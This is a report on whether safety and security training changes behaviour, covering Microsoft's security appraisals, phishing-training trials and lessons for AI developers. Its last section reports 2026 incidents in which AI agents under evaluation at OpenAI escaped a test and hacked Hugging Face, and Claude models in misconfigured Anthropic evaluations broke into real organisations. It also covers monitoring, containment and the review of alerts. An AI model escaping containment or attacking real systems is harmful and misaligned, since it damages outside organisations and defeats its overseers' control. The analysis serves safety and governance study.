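Microsoft, which added computer security to every employee's appraisal, is the best-documented recent example of a large company appraising all its staff on a safety subject. In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials, according to GeekWire. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the attack, reported in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", as Warren wrote in The Verge. The board called the attack entirely preventable and criticised the company for putting speed to market ahead of secure development, CIO Dive reported.

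Microsoft began with its leaders, saying in May 2024 that it would base part of senior executives' pay on progress in security. Chief executive Satya Nadella also told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, including releasing new features. If Holmström and Milgrom are right, this instruction probably matters, because an engineer who delays a feature to fix a weakness needs to know that the delay won't count against him.

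On 5 August 2024, Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's head of human resources, told employees that everyone would have a "Security Core Priority". One part was the same for all staff, and employees could add a second part for their own role. They would discuss their progress with their manager in regular reviews, usually held two or three times a year. GeekWire reported that reviews affect bonuses but that Microsoft would not say how much difference the new priority could make. Warren reported in *Every Microsoft employee is now being judged on their security work* that internal guidance described the priority as a key input to decisions about rewards. Microsoft says that by December 2024 every employee had a security priority and had discussed it with a manager.

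In these reviews, employees had to describe how their actions had affected Microsoft's security. An engineer who removed old passwords from a program would have a good answer. Someone in marketing might have little to report except finishing the required course, and the appraisal would then be just another attendance record. David Rice, an editor at People Managing People, made a similar objection in IT Brew's *Should security be considered in an employee’s performance review?* (2025). He thought security belonged in the reviews of IT and security staff but was more a matter of compliance for other employees. Others in the article supported including everyone, because one careless employee can expose a whole company.

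### What Microsoft's figures measure

Microsoft has published many figures about its security programme, but few concern what employees do. The table sorts the main figures by Kirkpatrick's levels.

| Figure | Published | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of employees completed required courses | April 2025 | None (attendance) |
| 50,000 employees took part in the Security Academy | April 2025 | None (attendance) |
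| Satisfaction with security courses rose from 144 to 170 | October 2025 | Reaction |
| Perceived relevance of the courses rose from 144 to 169 | October 2025 | Reaction |
| 95% completed a course on AI-powered attacks | November 2025 | None (attendance) |
| Engineers' sentiment about security rose by 9 points | November 2025 | Learning, at most (attitudes) |
| 99.5% of live secrets in code detected and dealt with | November 2025 | Partly behaviour, partly software |
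| 99.97% of user and device pairs have phishing-resistant sign-in | July 2026 | None (a technical control) |

In April 2025 Microsoft reported a 99 per cent completion rate for two courses, Security Foundations and Trust Code (its code of conduct), which is impressive for such a large company. Security Foundations takes 90 minutes a year, split into three sessions. A completion rate near 100 per cent is evidence of good administration when a company requires a course and can follow up with everyone who misses it.

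The satisfaction and relevance scores show how people reacted to the courses, though Microsoft does not explain the scale. Microsoft compares the 2025 scores with those from the financial year 2023, which ended more than a year before the appraisal rule. It rewrote the courses every year and attributes the rise to better content. That is more plausible than the idea that people enjoyed the courses more because their reviews covered security.

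The nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment is the closest of these figures to a measure of culture. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) measures the rise from February 2024, six months before Hogan's announcement, so the period also includes the government panel's criticism, Nadella's instructions and the redesign of training. The starting score may also have been unusually low, because the company had disclosed a Russian attack on its executives' email a month earlier. Without the survey questions or any scores between the two dates, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase followed the new rule. Engineers also knew by then which attitude their employer wanted, which may have influenced their answers.

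Improvements in technical controls show even less about training. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts phishing-resistant sign-in, which relies on a device or security key that a fake website can't copy, at 99.97 per cent. This kind of sign-in probably protects customers more than any course could. But once a company requires it, employees can no longer choose the unsafe method, so the figure doesn't measure their habits.

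The 99.5 per cent figure for secrets in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) is more relevant. Secrets are passwords and keys that give access to computer systems, and engineers sometimes leave them in program code by mistake. The figure covers finding secrets and dealing with them. Software can do much of the finding, so the percentage could rise even if engineers left as many secrets in code as before. The number of new secrets per thousand code changes would measure behaviour better.

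Microsoft says that tying executives' pay to security has led to measurable improvements, especially in how it handles secrets. The claim is plausible because executives can pay for better scanning software and give engineers time to clean up old code. But the company changed pay, training, software and management in the same period and has published no comparison that would separate their effects. Practical 365, a website for people who manage Microsoft's products, says it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the initiative is working.

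### Does the rule still stand?

Microsoft dropped the 2024 version of the rule in November 2025. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a copy of a Verge article, the company removed the security and diversity priorities from its reviews, along with the questions about what employees had done for each. In the simplified form, staff describe their results, how they achieved them, any recent setbacks and their goals. Microsoft told employees they would still have "at least one goal focused on security".

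Employees therefore still had to set a security goal, but no longer had to answer a separate question about what they had done for security. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that security remained a requirement. A specific goal, such as removing all secrets from one program by June, could be more useful than a paragraph of general claims about security, though a vague goal that nobody discusses would be less useful.

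There is no sign that Microsoft had withdrawn this weaker requirement by October 2026, though the clearest descriptions of it date from late 2025. Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, still called security a company priority. Microsoft said in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that it was strengthening "performance expectations" as part of its security culture, but its summary did not explain what that meant for individual reviews.

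The change made little difference to training completion. In July 2026 more than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed the Trust Code course, about the same as in April 2025, when the original rule was in force. Completion was so close to 100 per cent that the rule could not have had much visible effect in either direction.

Staff surveys are slightly more informative. In June 2026, 88 per cent of answers about prioritising security were favourable, one of the best results in a survey that 71 per cent of staff answered, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns*. Employees apparently still believed security counted seven months after the question disappeared from their reviews. But in a separate survey, ratings of managers had fallen by five points for coaching and four points for giving clear feedback, according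 to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Workers Feel Better About Their Jobs But Worse About Their Managers*. Neither question was about security, but the decline is still a concern because a security goal depends on managers to discuss it.

Microsoft has also attached larger consequences to performance reviews in Azure, its cloud computing division. Employees with the highest ratings will get additional stock, and those who fall short must have formal discussions with their managers, according to Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model*. Whether this helps security depends on what earns a high rating. If managers mainly reward new features, an engineer who stops to fix a weakness stands to lose more stock than before, even if the fix is listed among his goals.

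### Has anyone tested appraisal on its own?

No controlled study appears to have isolated the effect of appraisal on whether people use their safety training. The closest evidence is Zohar and Polachek's randomised trial, which gave supervisors private feedback based on their workers' ratings. If those ratings had decided the supervisors' bonuses, some might have pressed their crews for better scores instead of changing how they spoke to them.

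Feedback sometimes makes performance worse, which is another reason to be cautious about appraisals. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but performance got worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention to themselves and away from the task. An overall grade may do that, while a comment on three isolations that the supervisor watched keeps attention on how the equipment was locked off.

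To test appraisal properly, an employer could train all its crews and then choose half at random to have isolation included in their appraisals. Observers would visit unannounced, without knowing which crews were in which group, and managers would not see the observers' results. Several plants would have to take part, because one would have too few crews. A third group, whose supervisors watched and commented on isolations without linking this to appraisal, would show whether the formal review added anything to ordinary supervision.

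Microsoft was large enough to run such a test and had two opportunities. It could have introduced the security priority in randomly chosen divisions first, and a year later it could have removed the review question in the same way. Both times, its scanning software could have counted the new secrets engineers left in code, so the test would not have relied on self-reports.

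## Does security training change what office and technology staff do?

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or visiting a harmful website. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that phishing campaigns attributed to the group Scattered Spider broke into 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations in 2022 and 2023. Many employers train staff to spot such messages and then test them with simulated ones.

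These tests avoid several of the problems of observing nurses or maintenance workers. The employer's software logs every click. Staff don't know which emails are tests, so they have little reason to be more careful than usual. An employer can also randomly assign thousands of people to different kinds of training and keep testing them for months. The logs contain some errors, mainly because security software opens links automatically, which can look like a person clicking.

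### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. In four of the five groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which gave either general advice or advice about that email, either as text or through questions. In the fifth group, those who clicked saw only an error message.

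On average across the ten emails, 13.8 per cent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. After adjusting for differences between the emails and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent. This corresponds to an effect size of about 0.06, roughly a tenth of the average effects on behaviour in the meta-analyses of workplace safety training.

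A reduction this small does little to stop an attacker who needs only one person to click. If an attacker emails 20 people and each decides independently whether to click, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent without the training and 92 per cent with it.

However, the average understates the effect on people who received the training, because staff saw a training page only after clicking on a test email. About 10 per cent of all staff had clicked by the end of the first month and 56 per cent by the end of the eighth. If the number rose steadily, only about a quarter to a third of the trained groups had seen a page before a typical test. If those people account for the whole difference between the groups, the training cut their click rate by roughly four to seven percentage points. That would be a useful improvement, but they had to click on a test email first, and clicking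 on a real attacker's email would not have led to any training.

Employees also had to take an online security course every year, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed the course and whether they clicked. Those who had taken it in the past month did no better than those who were overdue to repeat it. The estimate was precise enough to rule out any substantial fading over the year. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have had either no effect or a lasting one. No effect is more likely, since knowledge of phishing usually fades within months.

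### Two other large trials

Rozema and Davis tested training at a US financial technology company between December 2024 and April 2025. They randomly assigned staff to watch videos and take a quiz, to do the same and then practise on sample phishing emails, or to receive training only after the study. Everyone in the first two groups had to complete the training, whether or not they had ever clicked on a phishing email. Within the next three months, each person received one test email. Trained staff clicked slightly more often than untrained staff, and the practice made no significant difference.

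The researchers present this as confirmation that training doesn't work, but the comparison is weaker than the total of 12,511 participants suggests. Only 462 people were in the untrained group, because the company needed most of its staff to complete their yearly training on time. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 2-percentage-point fall in the click rate to a 3.5-point rise, so they don't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

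An earlier and longer trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) report a 15-month trial at a large company whose business includes logistics, finance and transport. The company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for a test by doing something dangerous, such as entering a password. This half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The gap was larger for dangerous actions, with 2,730 in the trained half and 2,155 in the other.

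| Trial | Staff | Test emails per person | Click rate, trained | Click rate, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 8 | 6.1% | 5.2% |

One possible reason for the harm is that the page reassured people. In a survey after the trial, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the survey, and fewer still remembered the page, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

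In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later trial by some of the same researchers, training slightly reduced clicks. Ho and colleagues point out that the training worked no better than an email warning people about the consequences of failing another test. This suggests that people benefit from being reminded that phishing exists but learn little from the advice itself. If so, an employer could get most of the benefit from a short email.

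### Few people read the training page

In San Diego, most people did not pay attention to training shown straight after a mistake, although having just been fooled was supposed to make them attentive. Between 37 and 51 per cent of visits to the training page, depending on its type, lasted zero seconds, though software that blocks the page's timer may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and people completed the training on only 24 per cent. They were just as likely to complete it on later visits as on the first, so they had probably not grown tired of it and more likely had other work to do.

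On later tests, people who had finished a page with questions had about 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than people who saw such a page but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues consider whether careful people were simply more likely to finish, but they think the training itself probably helped, because people who finished a text page did no better than those who left it. This argument is not conclusive, because finishing the text page took only a click on a button at the bottom, while finishing the other kind meant answering every question. Finishing the questions may therefore have been a stronger sign that someone was already careful.

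Requiring everyone to finish the training would not necessarily help. It was already compulsory at the financial technology company, as was San Diego's yearly course. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, rewards did not improve the results, and training given later, when people had more time, worked as well as training given straight after the click.

The wording of the training page that people see after clicking on a test email may affect whether they click again. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of test emails sent to 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as how much email their job involves. Hydari and colleagues estimated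 that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, whereas pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger.

These results can help decide what to test next, but they are weak evidence for any particular design. The university showed a training page to everyone who clicked, so nobody knows how people would have behaved after clicking without seeing one. Each page also went with only one email, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

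### Why some studies find larger gains

Many earlier studies reported better results from training. Ho and colleagues note that volunteers in laboratory experiments often spend several minutes on the material, and spent 15 minutes in one study. Those experiments show what people can learn when they pay attention, but not how many employees will pay attention when they are busy at work.

Other studies followed employees at work and found that click rates fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison. Their before-and-after comparisons are unreliable because click rates depend far more on the choice of email than on training. In San Diego, 1.8 per cent of staff clicked on an email about their Outlook password and 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in December would see clicks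 fall by more than 90 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

To make tests comparable, Rozema and Davis used the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raters count the clues that an email is fake, such as spelling mistakes or an odd web address, and judge how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Staff clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. A security manager with a target for click rates could therefore meet it by sending easier tests. The scale may become less useful because attackers can use artificial intelligence to write emails without the mistakes that raters look for.

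Training may help more with hard emails than with easy ones. At the financial technology company, its effect on clicks appeared to be 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable for hard emails. Rozema and Davis say that the effect of training did not differ significantly with difficulty, but the *p*-value they give for clicks is 0.014, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result is fragile, because only about 170 people in the untrained group would have received a hard email. A trial with a larger untrained group should check it, since a serious attacker would send hard emails.

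Ho and colleagues cite another study, at a company with 19,000 employees, which concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. The study did not assign people to training at random and instead estimated the effect with a statistical model. They also cite a survey of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that spend more on training probably also spend more on security software, which could explain the link. Hydari and colleagues describe a more rigorous study, a trial of mindfulness-based training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message before acting on it. The trial found an improvement, so other methods may work even though standard training pages have had poor results.

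### Clicking and reporting

Besides lowering click rates, training could lead more people to report phishing emails. If one person reports an email quickly, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. Reporting is also more like speaking up than avoiding a link is, because it is a deliberate act that mainly helps other people.

Staff can report phishing emails quickly and keep doing so. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. People kept reporting at a steady rate for the whole 15 months. In the last five months, their reports would have let the company detect 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers. A second automatic check dealt with most reports, so the company's security staff had to examine only one or two a day.

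It is less clear that training increases reporting. At the financial technology company, 9.7 per cent of trained staff reported the test email, compared with 8.9 per cent of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an early poster on the same research, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis said that practice with sample emails raised reporting by 37 per cent. Its abstract gives a sample of about 4,000 people. In the full study, the increase was about 11 per cent and not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because staff at UC San Diego Health could report emails in several ways.

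Telling employees that they were right to report an email may encourage them to report again. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received such confirmation reported more emails than those who didn't. But employees could receive it only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email, and people who report a lot are more likely to have done so. The group that received confirmation would therefore be expected to report more even if confirmation had no effect. Comparing everyone assigned to receive confirmation with everyone else would avoid this problem.

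### How quickly phishing training fades

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, evaluated a course at a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees. The three-to-four-hour course covered phishing, passwords and general security. Different groups of employees judged pictures of 20 emails, half of them phishing, at different times before and after the course.

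The researchers measured how well people could tell the two kinds of email apart, using a score called *d′* (which is not the effect size *d*):

*d′* = *z*(share of phishing emails caught) − *z*(share of genuine emails wrongly flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who catches 80 per cent of phishing emails and wrongly flags 20 per cent of genuine ones scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Someone who flags 90 per cent of both kinds scores zero, because they are suspicious but can't tell the two apart.

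The average score was 1.11 before the course, 2.13 straight after it and 1.60 four months later, when about half of the gain had been lost. After six and eight months, scores were no longer significantly better than before the course. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues later found in *Phishing awareness and education* that a gain was still significant after five months, and they recommended a reminder at about six months.

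Only 37 people took the test at six months, so the average would have had to be about 0.45 above the starting score to count as significant. More than a third of the original gain could have remained without being statistically significant, so the result does not show that the gain disappears between the fifth and sixth months.

At six months, Reinheimer and colleagues gave other employees one of four reminders: a text, a shorter text, a video or a set of interactive examples. All except the shorter text produced scores significantly better than those before the course. Six months later, the employees who had seen the video or the interactive examples still did significantly better. The paper reports the result for the longer text as significant in one place and not significant in another. These later results come from groups of only 12 to 17 people who had volunteered for the test twice,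 so they are a poor basis for choosing between a video and a text, but they suggest that a reminder of about eight minutes can restore much of what people learned from a half-day course.

This study measured learning, in Kirkpatrick's terms, because people knew they were looking for phishing emails. Just after the course, the gain was equivalent to an effect size of about 0.9, compared with 0.06 for clicks in San Diego. The courses and organisations differed, so training does not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who can find the fake among 20 pictures may not think to look for one while answering email at work.

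### Training engineers to write secure code

Software engineers also take courses in secure coding, which teach them to avoid weaknesses such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database. None of these phishing trials tested such courses, so the trials' results may not apply to secure coding. Secure coding might be easier to improve through training than responses to phishing, because an engineer has hours to think about a piece of code and a colleague often reviews it, whereas someone reading email may decide in seconds. But unlike someone reading a phishing email, an engineer with a deadline has a reason to skip a security check.

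To find out whether a course changes the code engineers write, a company could train randomly chosen teams before the rest, then have reviewers examine ordinary code from all teams without knowing which had been trained. Suppose reviewers find a weakness in 5 per cent of code changes by untrained engineers. By the same formula as for safe acts, detecting a fall to 2.5 per cent would take about 900 changes in each group, and a fall to 4 per cent about 6,700, before allowing for similarities within teams. A large software company makes enough changes for such a trial, and automatic scanners could do some of the reviewing, though they find only certain kinds of weakness.

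### Filters, warnings and security keys

Technical safeguards can reduce the harm from phishing without relying as heavily on people to notice it. Lain and colleagues also tested warnings in their trial. A third of employees saw no warning on the test emails, a third saw a short one saying that the email looked suspicious, and a third saw one that listed the reasons. The click rate was about 10.1 per cent without a warning, 3.6 per cent with the short one and 3.3 per cent with the detailed one. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, while the training page increased them in the same company over the same months.

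The warnings would probably work less well in everyday use. The company put them only on the test emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant a fake. A real filter also puts warnings on some genuine emails, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

Better filters can reduce the number of phishing emails that reach staff. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Even if the filter catches 99.9 per cent of malicious emails, about 15,000 a month could still get through. If staff clicked on these at the rates in the trial, they would click about 2,070 times a month without training and 1,800 times with it. Raising the filter's success rate to 99.95 per cent would halve the clicks without training to about 1,035. This is only an illustration, since the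 emails that get past a better filter may be the most convincing, and nobody has said what the improvement would cost.

Other safeguards limit the damage after someone has clicked. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, not on a fake copy. A hardware security key, like those in Microsoft's phishing-resistant sign-in, will not work on a fake site either. Both can protect an employee who believes the email. Ho and colleagues think such measures probably offer better value than training, although they did not test them and acknowledge that they can be awkward to use.

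A person can still copy a password out of the password manager and paste it into a fake site, and a security key does not stop anyone from opening a harmful attachment or paying a false invoice. An employer that uses these tools still needs staff to report suspicious messages, and should teach them how. The teaching takes a few minutes, and the employer can check whether it worked by counting how many people report the next test email and timing the first report.

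## What does this evidence mean for safety training at AI developers?

AI developers have to isolate test environments much as the chemical plant isolates machines. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can do dangerous things such as break into computers, and someone has to make sure it can't reach the internet during the test. In 2026, models undergoing such tests at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attacked real organisations.

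No AI developer appears to have published a study of whether its staff training changes behaviour. Outsiders have to rely on regulations and on the companies' own safety policies and accounts of incidents.

### The EU's indicators of a healthy risk culture

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is the nearest thing to an official standard for safety culture at AI developers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on culture.

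In Measure 8.3 of that chapter, companies commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The measure concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. It lists seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture.

| Indicator | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff | Support at work |
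| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Support at work |
| Staff who assess risk have suitable incentives and enough independence | Support at work |
| In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Safety climate and learning |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Behaviour |
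| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Information sent |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about risks | Support at work |

None of these is course attendance. The annual notice about whistleblowing comes closest, because a company can send it to everyone without knowing whether anyone has read it. Four of the seven concern conditions at work, which is sensible because safe habits disappeared quickly in the food factory once the feedback stopped.

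The survey and the reporting channels are the easiest indicators to turn into numbers, but the numbers need careful interpretation. Staff may know which survey answers their employer wants, and a rise in reports can be good or bad news. The code partly addresses the second problem by including whether the company acts on reports "appropriately", though the company decides what that means. Specific figures would be more informative, for example that staff raised 60 concerns in a year, managers decided on 50 of them within two weeks and 20 led to a change. The indicators are only examples, so a company need not use them all.

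The code does list staff training as a way to make people aware of insider threats. Those threats include AI models as well as people, so the training should cover a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company can use another method if it explains how that method achieves the same aim. The code also lists periodic "personnel integrity testing", which could provide evidence of how staff behave. A company might send staff an improper request for access and see who grants it. The code lists email filtering as a measure against phishing, but not training, which fits the disappointing results of the phishing trials.

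### Laws and safety frameworks

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the rules for employees of AI developers. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also give staff who manage those risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever made the report. The summary mentions no duty to train staff. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

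Training could still become a legal duty in California if a company promises it in its framework. The state can fine large developers up to a million dollars each time they fail to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises two emergency drills a year, skipping one might count as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise only "appropriate training", which an attendance record would satisfy.

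Staff clearly need some training on the reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents but 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An engineer on night duty needs to recognise that something may be an incident and know whom to call, but doesn't need to memorise the deadlines.

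The companies' frameworks are mostly vague about how they manage safety internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from AI and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for the governance section, which has risk culture as one of its six parts, was 20 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

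A company that copied each competitor's best governance practice would have scored 75 per cent, so the low scores do not reflect an unsolved technical problem. But the scores depend on what companies wrote down, and a company may train its staff well without mentioning it, or promise training and never provide it.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. They had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

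*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

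In late May, a team at OpenAI saw that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

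Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

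It is hard to say whether training would have helped, because we don't know why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes the company's report for not explaining its employees' reasoning. If they did not see the danger, practice with similar alerts might have helped. If they followed a rule with too high a threshold for stopping, the rule needed to change. If they were worried but expected trouble for delaying a release, a course would have done little unless their managers changed too.

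The changes OpenAI announced mainly concern systems and procedures. The plan in its technical report covers containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). At the time, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI considered it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. These measures don't depend on anyone remembering a course, but reviewers still have to be willing to say no.

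OpenAI has also published some evidence about response times. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, the system raised an alert at a point in the records more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

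These results are encouraging about the software but less informative about the staff, because one quick response may not be typical and a replay can't show what a person would have decided. In June, staff also looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue.

### A reporting channel and three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that any employee could flag a suspected incident for its safety and alignment teams to review. The company would publicly disclose straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12 business days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The deadlines are useful because employees can see whether the company meets them.

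Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three members of its safety team for mishandling sensitive information. The three warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

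Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but engineers deciding whether to report a problem will act on what they believe happened. An anonymous survey of the kind described in the EU code could show whether staff had become more reluctant to speak up, provided that OpenAI had asked the same questions before the dismissals. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a new reporting channel should increase it and fear would reduce it.

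### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using.

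The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic says that carefully testing every route to the internet before the evaluations, or monitoring the evaluations while they ran, could have helped prevent the incidents. The equivalent at the chemical plant would be two contractors each assuming the other had locked the switch. A course on the importance of isolation would probably not have helped, since both companies presumably knew that already. They needed a required check and someone responsible for doing it.

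Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, introduced such a check. Anthropic and its partners must now verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Software blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions staff training.

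Training might help more with another problem Anthropic describes. Its automated monitors flagged flaws in some environments where models practise tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also show reviewers what later happened in the environments they had approved. Otherwise, a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a warning may never find out, and will have no reason to judge the next one differently.

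In the spring, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Reassigning engineers is a stronger response to competing priorities than adding a security goal to an appraisal, because the engineers no longer had to finish new features at the same time. But Anthropic acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

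Anthropic says its approach to the incidents is consistent with a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which investigators look for faults in the system and avoid punishing individuals. This should make people more willing to report mistakes, but Anthropic gives no figures on whether it does. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both describing their own failures. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research have published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents too.

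### Culture is not an operating system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn AI developers against treating safety culture as a tool. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they say engineers tend to think of culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but a company can't add a piece of it and expect a predictable reduction in risk.

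They accept that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. But they argue that when a junior employee objects, the result depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

The two OpenAI employees who sent the emails did what a course in speaking up teaches. After such a course, an evaluation would have counted their emails as successful transfer of training, even though the tests went ahead as before. An AI developer that trains engineers to raise concerns should therefore also train managers to respond to them, and measure what the managers do.

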